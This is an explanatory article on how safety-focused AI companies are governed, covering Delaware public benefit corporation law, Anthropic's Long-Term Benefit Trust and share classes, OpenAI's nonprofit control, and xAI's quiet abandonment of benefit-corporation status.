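# Corporate governance of safety-focused AI companies: public-benefit structures, departures from rivals and the claim to be safer

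## Why do some AI companies build safety into their corporate structure?

Corporate governance is the rules and people that determine who controls a company and for whose benefit it runs. It takes an unusual form at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the best-known frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest current capability. Both are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. At each company, a body responsible for protecting that purpose picks most or all of the directors.

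A safety-focused AI company is a frontier AI company whose founders gave safe development as a founding purpose. The label refers to that stated aim and does not imply a good safety record. Some of these companies were founded by people who had left a rival. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, left OpenAI. The argument for giving such a company an unusual structure is that the people who ordinarily control a company collect its gains but would bear only a small part of the damage if a powerful AI system caused a catastrophe.

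### Who decides what a company does

A company's ownership is divided into shares, also called stock. Stockholders have a claim on the company's profits and usually a vote, but they do not run the company. They elect directors, who form the board. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires everyone else. Executives therefore normally decide whether to release a new AI model, and the board considers the question only if the directors ask to or the company's rules require it. However, stockholders can vote out directors, and directors can dismiss the chief executive.

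Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and those it serves. When Anthropic announced the trust that now elects most of its board in 2023, it pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors in an ordinary corporation, and that directors often take part of their pay in shares. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may favour customers or the public over stockholders, and courts give boards wide discretion in routine business decisions. Whichever legal view is right, these incentives all encourage directors to put stockholders' financial interests first.

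In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk to illustrate the pressure on directors to put price first. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their fiduciary duty by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

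A company can issue several classes of stock with different voting rights, typically so that founders can sell most of the shares and keep most of the votes. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, is one example. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class A share sold to the public carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten. Class B holders, chiefly Musk, also elect a majority of the board on their own. A group of fund overseers complained that Musk could lose the top posts only by voting against himself (Fortune, 2026).

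Unequal voting rights are no longer unusual. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites finance professor Jay Ritter's count that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic's founders also hold a special voting share. A second special share, which is rarer, lets trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of its directors.

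A nonprofit parent also separates control of a company from financial interest in it. A nonprofit has no owners and may not pay out profits. Its directors must serve its charitable purpose, with oversight from a state attorney general, and it can control a for-profit company. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the for-profit's stock after the reorganisation of October 2025, but it appoints every director. Microsoft appoints no directors, although it held roughly 27% of the stock.

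An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. It raises money and lets early owners sell. The company must also publish a long legal description of itself, so much of what outsiders know about control of Anthropic comes from its October 2026 filing. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. OpenAI is still unlisted, but its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

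### Capital, returns and harm to outsiders

Even founders who worry mainly about safety need investors, who expect a return, because charitable donors do not supply the sums an AI company needs. In a post reproduced in part in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that making its services broadly available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the money Anthropic had raised at $141 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

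Anthropic also defends accepting the money by arguing that useful safety research depends on building frontier models, and that only a commercially viable company can push its rivals toward better practice. That may be true, but it is a convenient belief for a company that wants to build frontier models, and any competitor could use the same reasoning to justify going faster.

The argument for an unusual structure starts from externalities, which are harms or benefits that a deal imposes on people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with it and so nothing to bargain with. Anthropic expects the externalities of AI to be unusually large, from national security risks to threats to humanity as a whole, and says that law and social norms have not caught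 up. A board that answers only to stockholders will serve outsiders worse as the harm to them grows.

An example makes the gap concrete. All of its numbers are invented. A company worth $500 billion can release a model that will earn it $10 billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model causes $5 trillion of harm to people outside the company. The expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is:

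0.01 × $5,000 billion = $50 billion

That is five times the gain. Counting everybody, the release loses $40 billion on average.

The owners face a different sum because of limited liability, the rule that stockholders can lose the value of their shares but do not have to pay the company's debts out of their own pockets. If the catastrophe happens, claims from victims swallow the company and the shares become worthless. The owners therefore have a 99% chance of gaining $10 billion and a 1% chance of losing $500 billion:

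0.99 × $10 billion − 0.01 × $500 billion = $4.9 billion

The stockholders gain from the release, but outsiders can expect to lose about $45 billion, even after collecting everything the company has. Directors who looked only at the stockholders' returns would approve it.

The argument is somewhat weaker for a larger company, because its owners have more to lose. On the same invented figures, the owners of a company worth $2 trillion would refuse the release at a 1% risk of catastrophe. Size is relevant because Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* listed Anthropic among three American companies that could go public in 2026 at more than $1 trillion. But the owners' interests would still differ from everyone else's, though by less. The owners of the $2 trillion company would profit from the release at any risk below about 0.5%, while for everyone taken together it stops being worthwhile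 above 0.2%.

The calculation is crude in other ways. Stockholders would also suffer in a real catastrophe. Customers may gain more from a model than they pay for it. Nobody can measure the chance of disaster as precisely as "1%" suggests. Externalities can also be positive. Anthropic expects enormous benefits to health and safety, and if outsiders stood to gain enough, ordinary owners would release too little. The argument therefore supports a board that considers outsiders' interests, but does not by itself support delay.

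Corporate structure is one of several remedies. Regulation could forbid the release, and a law requiring AI companies to carry enough insurance would make them pay for much of the harm. Both depend on a legislature, but founders can rewrite their own charter without one, which probably explains much of the appeal of using corporate structure.

The public benefit form also has drawbacks. ABC News noted that shareholders generally dislike it because it moves power from them to the board. Axios wrote that Anthropic's status might lead some investors to discount the stock, which would make raising capital more expensive. Benefit to humanity is also harder to measure than profit, so directors with a broad public purpose may be able to justify almost any decision.

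### The companies compared

The table covers seven companies. Meta is there for comparison, as a conventional company that did not begin with a promise about safe AI.

| Company | Founding year | Present legal form | Who appoints the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Delaware public benefit corporation, listed on Nasdaq | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; stockholders elect three, with 50.1% of the votes in the co-founders' hands |
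| OpenAI | 2015; for-profit arm 2019 | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent, unlisted | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors |
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind; merged with Google Brain in 2023 | Part of Alphabet, a listed conventional corporation | Alphabet's stockholders elect Alphabet's board; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes |
| Meta | 2004, as Facebook | Listed conventional corporation | Stockholders, with a majority of votes in Mark Zuckerberg's hands |
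| xAI | 2023 | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation, since February 2026 | Musk, through Class B shares and a majority of all votes |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Privately held corporation | Terms not public |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Public benefit corporation at its founding, privately held | Terms not public |

The Anthropic row combines the share terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the number of directors that *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gave on the day the shares began trading. The OpenAI row needs a qualification from the *November update* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan. The update agrees that only the nonprofit can appoint directors but says its right to dismiss them is not exclusive. For xAI, the investors' association CII (2026) concluded from SpaceX's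 terms that Musk would control the election of the entire board. It is harder to tell who picks the directors of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, because private companies need not publish the agreements that settle this.

Founder control and mission protection can look alike from outside because both keep ordinary investors from deciding. At Meta or SpaceX, a founder with a majority of the votes can choose whether to give up profit for safety, and nobody else can insist on it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a body separate from the chief executive has the legal power to choose a majority of the board and a duty to a stated purpose. Anthropic mixes the two methods because its founders control most other stockholder votes. Like SpaceX, it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which allows it exemptions from some of the exchange's requirements for independent directors.

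### Three separate claims

Admirers and critics of safety-focused companies often conflate three claims: that the structure protects the mission, that the founders left a rival for safety reasons, and that the company is in fact safer. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false, and each requires different evidence.

Whether a structure protects a mission depends on charters, voting rights and the people who hold them. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the company's arrangement as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. This is the company's judgment of its own rules, and it is not evidence of how its models behave. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little. A legal right to intervene also protects the mission only if somebody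 uses it. Even a well-protected mission does not necessarily make a company cautious, because directors who sincerely believe that humanity gains when their company leads could vote for speed.

Anthropic's co-founders came from OpenAI, as did Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence and Mira Murati of Thinking Machines Lab. Leaving a rival can be good evidence of what a founder believed at the time, particularly if they gave up a lot to do so. But people also leave over authority, money and personal quarrels, and founders raising funds have a strong incentive to emphasize their most principled motive. Even a founder who was sincere in 2021 may run a very different company five years later, with public stockholders and hundreds of billions of dollars of computing to pay for.

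The claim to be safer is about what a company tests for, what it refuses to release, whether it keeps its promises, and what its models do once people use them. A company with a conventional board could do better on all of these than one with an elaborate trust.

A company's good conduct is hard to interpret when it doesn't reduce profit. Anthropic says that in most day-to-day decisions the public benefit and commercial success do not conflict, and often reinforce each other. If so, a company that cared only about profit would make most of those decisions the same way. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly.

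## What does a public benefit corporation have to do?

The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh other people's interests against profit, but the law leaves the balance almost entirely to them. Delaware law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, as it does most large American companies. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter has eight short sections (361 to 368), and ordinary corporate law covers everything else.

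### Balancing three interests

Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the company's charter. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document a company files with the state. The section does not rank or weight the three interests.

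Each company writes its own public benefit, and almost anything qualifies, because the benefit only has to have a positive effect on some group other than stockholders or reduce harm. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An earlier version from 2021, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Neither version uses the word "safety", and "responsible" could describe either holding a model back or releasing it with safeguards.

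A balancing decision satisfies a director's fiduciary duty to the company and its stockholders if it is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is very easy to meet, because a decision can pass even if most people think it was wrong, as long as some sensible person would approve it.

The invented release from the previous section would earn a company $10 billion but carry a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The directors of a public benefit corporation could refuse it, and a stockholder who sued over the lost $10 billion would very probably lose. The law would protect the directors equally if they approved it after a careful briefing, on the grounds that nobody knows whether the risk is 1% and that customers would benefit. A stockholder who thought this reckless would have to show that no sensible person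 could have agreed.

Section 365 also favours directors who own the company's stock. Owning it does not by itself give them a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A founder with billions of dollars in stock can therefore count as disinterested when choosing between profit and safety.

The other rule concerns personal liability. Delaware lets companies waive claims for damages against directors who were careless, but not against directors who were disloyal or acted in bad faith. Under section 365, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the three interests does not count as disloyal or acting in bad faith for this purpose, unless the charter provides otherwise. Even a stockholder who won such a case might therefore get a court order about the decision but no money from the directors.

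### Who can sue

The people a company affects cannot enforce the balancing requirement. Directors must consider their interests, but that requirement creates no legal duty to them. Someone injured by a company's product can still sue on ordinary grounds. OpenAI, for example, faces several wrongful-death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence (Fortune, 2026). But a member of the public cannot go to court before a release to argue that the directors gave safety too little weight.

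The subchapter also gives state attorneys general no power to enforce the balance. OpenAI is a partial exception in practice, because attorneys general oversee its nonprofit parent.

Only stockholders can sue, and section 367 sets a minimum holding for them. In a private company, they must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. In a company listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

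For Anthropic, going public made an enormous difference to this threshold. Its last private funding round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). On that valuation, the minimum holding was:

0.02 × $965 billion = $19.3 billion

Only the very largest investors, or a coalition of them, could have sued. (The figure is approximate, because a funding-round valuation may count shares that the company has not yet issued.) On November 18, Anthropic (2026) set the price of its public offering at $83 a share. Once the shares were listed, the minimum holding at that price became:

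$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

The threshold fell by a factor of nearly 10,000, and a small fund or a wealthy individual can now meet it. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. Because 2% of that would be $30 billion, the $2 million limit applies.

Meeting the threshold only lets a case begin. In a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, the plaintiff must generally also have owned shares when the directors made the decision. The plaintiff must then overcome the protection in section 365. An investor who thinks the directors gave too little weight to profit can use the same right, so the lower threshold does not especially help people worried about safety.

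### Reporting on the public benefit

A public benefit corporation must send its stockholders a statement about its public benefit and its effects on other people at least every two years. Section 366 requires the statement to include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, objective facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore both sets the standards and assesses the company against them. The company does not have to publish the statement, use anyone else's standard or obtain outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

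Anthropic does more than this minimum by publishing a report, which it promises to do every year. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) divides its assessment into five "pillars". On the accompanying web page, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, the company gives a goal for each:

- **AI safety problems:** developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm.
- **Universal safety practice:** AI developers everywhere work safely, with industry norms and regulation to keep them doing so.
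- **Democracy and stability:** democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace.
- **Prosperity:** AI brings unprecedented economic growth that helps every person pursue a good life.
- **Shared benefits:** the gains and opportunities from AI reach people everywhere.

These goals concern the whole world, and a single company can achieve only part of any of them. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, acknowledges in the foreword that some depend on governments and other organisations. That is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to identify. If regulation stays weak, for instance, a reader cannot easily tell whether Anthropic did too little or legislators ignored it. The goals can also conflict. A company might release a model sooner to keep democracies in the lead, or delay it to solve a safety problem first.

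Amodei gives examples of progress. The World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to produce its Ebola situation report in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. Security workers used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. These are real benefits, but they come from people using Anthropic's product, so a company interested only in profit would have welcomed them too. They are therefore weak evidence about how the directors balance profit against anything else.

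Anthropic makes the assessment itself, but the report closes with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they are better placed than its managers to criticise it. But their commentary is not an outside audit, because they largely chose the board whose record they are discussing.

The experts the Associated Press consulted about Anthropic's stock market filing thought the company had wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Kreps, the Cornell professor, warned that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about it. Gadinis was more hopeful about a stock market listing. He expects investors to ask many questions and companies to answer them, partly to win trust, and thinks this pressure could matter as much as Anthropic's governance rules.

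### Leaving the form

A public benefit corporation can become an ordinary one by deleting the public benefit from its charter. This used to require the approval of two-thirds of the voting stock, and Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on the special votes for such changes. Delaware removed the two-thirds rule in 2020. Now, as with most other charter amendments, the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it. A company can set a higher threshold in its own charter.

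At Anthropic, the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, so under the default rule a departure would need their votes and no other stockholder's. But the board would have to propose it first, and the trust elects most of the board.

Musk's company xAI shows how quietly a company can give up benefit status. According to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's online business portal, X.AI Corp. began as an ordinary corporation on March 9, 2023. That April it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form, with the stated purpose of having a material positive impact on society and the environment. On paper, Nevada requires more than Delaware, including a yearly outside assessment and a published report, according to The Decoder.

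xAI gave up the status in May 2024, after about 13 months, without publicising the change. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, set out what happened next. From November 2024, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, xAI continued to describe itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation, most recently in May 2025. The press believed it still was one. That same month, Fortune (2025) named xAI alongside Anthropic as an AI company that had chosen the public benefit form. The truth came out in August 2025, some 15 months after the change, when CNBC and the legal advocacy group LASST reported it.

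The people xAI had promised to benefit could not vote on the change and did not hear about it for more than a year. A listed company would find it much harder to make such a change quietly, because it has to tell all its stockholders about a proposed charter amendment before they vote. A majority could still approve the amendment, however.

### Does permission to put safety first matter?

Critics of the public benefit corporation say it lets directors care about safety but doesn't require them to. Defenders reply that the permission is valuable because stockholders can otherwise sue over lost profit.

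Anthropic and lawyers who advised it describe the board's obligations differently. In its stock market filing, Anthropic told investors that it is "required to balance" the three interests. Yale law professor John Morley and corporate lawyers David Berger and Amy Simmerman, who all advised Anthropic on the trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the corporate form "allows" the board to pursue all three interests. Both descriptions are accurate, because directors have to consider the public benefit but can decide how much profit to give up for it, including none.

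The defenders' best legal support is a case about an ordinary corporation, *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The two controlling stockholders of the website craigslist wanted to preserve its community-minded culture and did not much care about making more money. They used their seats on the board to adopt a defence against eBay, a minority stockholder. A Delaware court struck it down, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation may not openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for stockholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could defend such a policy as part of the balance. Gadinis makes a similar point about takeovers, using the example of the Twitter sale.

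The practical advantage is probably smaller than these examples suggest. Courts already give ordinary boards wide discretion, and directors can usually describe caution as good business, since a dangerous release could lead to lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. The extra protection matters mainly when directors admit that a safety measure will cost stockholders money they will never recover. That should be rare, but it is the situation safety-focused founders say they need an unusual structure for.

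The public benefit form is supposed to make large commitments to public purposes easier, and Anthropic has made one. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it pledged 5% of its shares to a fund for public purposes, with another 2% at the board's discretion each time the company's value rises by half from a set baseline. At the offering valuation, 5% would be worth about $75 billion. An ordinary corporation can also give to charity, but a stockholder could more easily challenge a commitment of that size. The pledge doesn't clearly show how much freedom the directors have, because Anthropic made it subject to stockholder approval and will own the fund itself.

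Critics base their case on incentives. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) interviewed Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School about what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita had argued in earlier work with Lucian Bebchuk that corporate leaders who are free to help other groups have little reason to do so at stockholders' expense, since their pay and jobs depend on stockholders. Leaders of a public benefit corporation depend on stockholders in the same ways.

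Other scholars doubt that the form is enough. According to Fortune, Jesse Fried of Harvard argues that OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation did not solve the underlying problem with its governance. After studying OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the law professors Fan and Nguyen proposed that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Such a rule would at least make someone responsible for raising safety, although a committee without the power to stop a release could still be overruled.

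The record of other public benefit corporations does little to settle the dispute. The listed ones that the Associated Press named, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic and sell nothing that could cause a catastrophe. The critics are right that the form alone gives the public very little protection, and the choices Anthropic and OpenAI made support that view. Anthropic added a trust to elect most of its directors. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control and put its directors under a stricter duty on safety questions than Delaware's standard rules impose.

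## Who controls Anthropic?

Two groups share legal control of Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of its seven directors. The seven co-founders choose the other three and control almost everything else that stockholders vote on. Executives run the company from day to day, led by Dario Amodei, the chief executive and one of the co-founders. People who bought shares on the stock market in November 2026 own part of the company but cannot outvote either group.

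### How the trust began

Anthropic planned for an outside check on its board almost from the start. Its investment documents from 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan, and the committee became a trust.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, meaning its trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. That purpose is the same as Anthropic's, and the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company balances it responsibly against stockholders' financial interests.

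The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust get their main power from Class T, a class of stock that Anthropic created for them in 2023, which lets them elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors they could elect rose in steps, triggered by dates and by the amount of money Anthropic raised, and had to reach a majority within four years. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct an experimental design and believed that young companies often work best with few people to consult. Under an earlier version of the company's charter, the last step came in November 2024.

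A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes, together with either the board or the other stockholders, but it included this route in case the experiment failed. Morley and colleagues, who had advised on the trust, explained that the required supermajority would grow over time. The earlier charter first set it at 75% of the voting power, with an alternative route through separate majorities of the founders and of the holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy. In November 2025 the threshold rose to 85%, so that any group with more than 15% of the votes could block such a change.

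### The trustees and the directors

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Only one of the original five remains: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust. Three others serve with him:

- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
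- Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and joined the trust in mid-2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defence and technology and joined in October 2026.

The fifth seat was empty when Stubbs joined. Anthropic (2026) had announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, would fill it. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing public suggests that he was lenient toward Anthropic as a trustee, but his move shows a weakness in the trust's independence. Even a trustee who owns no stock may hope for a senior job at the company and so have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives.

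The table of directors follows *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that described the board on October 7, shortly before the listing.

| Director | Background | Who elected them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; lead independent director | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
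| Empty seat | Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, held it until May 2026 | The trust fills it |
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder, president and chair of the board | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture investor | Preferred stockholders |

Anthropic's announcement about Liddell did not mention the trust, so loops worked out by elimination who had elected him. Since the listing, a single general vote of stockholders fills the last three seats.

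The trust's appointees became a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, when the trustees added Narasimhan, about 17 months after the trustees had gained the right to elect a majority. The appointees lost their majority in May, when Kreps resigned, leaving three trust appointees and three other directors. Under the charter in force in October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months, the trustees had a legal right to choose most of the board, but Amodei's side would have won a vote that split the trust's appointees from the other directors.

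### Five classes of stock

Since the listing, Anthropic has had five classes of stock. Some carry economic rights, meaning a claim on the company's profits and value, and others exist only to assign votes. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
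| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
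| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |

Class N shares let Anthropic take billions of dollars from its suppliers without giving them votes. The shares normally convert to Class A when a holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer, so a partner cannot gain votes by waiting. The 5% of the company that Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund is also Class N, so the fund gives no one extra votes. Amazon has separately agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

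Suppliers can still influence Anthropic through their contracts. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reported that Google paid about $10 billion for stock around the time of the listing and that Anthropic could request another $10 billion from it, subject to conditions. Rijo found that Google could tie such funding to revenue targets. Regardless of who elected the board, it might have to consider those targets if it wanted to delay a profitable model. The pressure is probably modest for now, because Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the accompanying private sale.

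#### The founders' share

Before its listing, Anthropic asked stockholders to approve special voting rights for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The resulting Class F share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Its members are co-founders Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Anthropic justified the arrangement by saying that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL.

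A majority of the remaining co-founders decides how the LLC votes. If there is no majority, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The 50.1% does not shrink if the company issues more stock or if the co-founders give away most of their wealth. Each co-founder has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic stock, but Lichtenberg noted that a co-founder could give away 98% and still have a say over Class F. Dario Amodei also votes the Class A shares of two charities under agreements that the charities cannot revoke.

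Class F disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the LLC. Until then, the group can keep the same power as it shrinks. With seven members, four must agree on how to vote, but if only three were left, two could cast 50.1% of the general votes.

#### The employees' vote

Employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor. The class has few powers, but the board's nominating committee can put the choice of one of the four trust-elected directors to an employee vote.

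If the committee did so, the trustees would freely choose only three of the seven directors, and the founders would also choose three. Employees would pick the seventh, who could break any tie among the other six. Many employees may care more about safety than an ordinary investor would, but they work for the executives this director would oversee, and many have a large financial stake in Anthropic's success.

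Anthropic has used its exemption as a "controlled company" to put Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and senior executive, on the committee. She therefore helps decide whether the trustees remain free to choose all four directors.

#### After the founders

Once Class F is gone, the Class A holders will control general votes, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The trust's share does not expire, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

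The board will also move to staggered three-year terms, with directors divided into three groups of similar size so that about a third of the seats come up for election each year. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually.

While Class T exists, staggered terms add little protection against a takeover, because a buyer who owned every Class A share could still elect only three of the seven directors. Staggered terms would matter much more if Class T no longer existed, because the buyer would probably need to win two annual elections to gain a majority.

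### If public stockholders oppose the founders

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic pay for an outside safety audit before every major release. The co-founders oppose the idea, and every other Class A holder votes for it.

The co-founders first vote within the LLC. If at least four of the seven agree to oppose the audit, the LLC casts all 50.1% of the general votes against it, and the proposal has already failed. Their own Class A shares widen the margin. Each holds about 240 million, or roughly 1.7 billion in total. At the offering price of $83, a company worth $1.5 trillion has about 18 billion shares, so the co-founders own around 9% of them. They must own at least that fraction of Class A, because some of the 18 billion are Class N shares. Their total is therefore at least:

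50.1% + (0.09 × 49.9%) ≈ 54.6%

The pension fund loses by at least nine percentage points despite winning over every other stockholder who can vote.

The result changes if the co-founders are divided. Suppose three support the audit, three oppose it and one abstains. Neither side has a majority in the LLC, so the LLC's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other stockholders. If 80% of the Class A votes support the audit, 80% of the LLC's votes do too, and the proposal passes easily. Even then, Anthropic might not have to commission the audit, because stockholder proposals of this kind are usually only advisory in the United States.

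The pension fund would also fail if it tried to replace directors. The LLC would outvote it on three of the seats, and the fund has no vote on the four that the trust fills. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

Stockholders still have a few options. Delaware law gives a class of stock its own vote on charter amendments that would worsen that class's rights. Stockholders with enough shares can sue over a breach of duty. They can also sell their shares, and if enough of them did, the falling price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay employees in stock.

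### If the trustees oppose a release

Now suppose Anthropic's executives plan to release a model next week, and the trustees believe it is too dangerous. The trustees cannot order them to stop. In its stock market filing, Anthropic expressly denied the trust authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trustees would have to work through the board:

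1. **Finding out about the plan.** The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, so they may well hear of it. They also have a right to advance notice of certain actions. The examples loops gives are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Selling customers access to a model is probably not a "transfer" in this sense, so the trustees may have no legal right to a warning.
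2. **Getting the question to the board.** The executives need not ask the directors about a release unless Anthropic's internal rules require it. However, the directors can demand a vote on a particular release, or adopt a rule that all major releases need their approval. The board's safety and risk committee would be an obvious place to start, because in October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust had elected.
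3. **Winning the vote.** If all four trust-elected directors are in office and oppose the release, they win by four votes to three. If one of them supports it, they lose by the same margin. With one of their seats empty, as it was in early October, the vote could be tied, and the chief executive would then have had the deciding vote.
4. **Replacing directors.** Trust-elected directors owe their duties to Anthropic, so they must use their own judgement and need not obey the trustees. If one refuses to oppose the release, the trustees can remove that director and elect another. But they need to find somebody suitable, and the nominating committee might send the choice to the employees.
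5. **Enforcing the decision.** A board majority can order the executives to hold the model back. If they refuse, it can dismiss the chief executive.

The trustees' power is much better suited to changing Anthropic's leadership over a year than to stopping a launch planned for next week. They could stop the launch within days if four directors already agreed with them, but otherwise the model would probably be on sale long before they succeeded. The seat that Kreps left in May was still empty more than four months later, which suggests how long a replacement can take when nobody is in a hurry.

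This is roughly what Anthropic intended. In 2023 it wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. It said the trust could, for example, ensure that leaders had incentives to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. Directors who know that the trustees can remove them may be more cautious even before a dispute begins. This could be valuable, but outsiders would find it very hard to observe.

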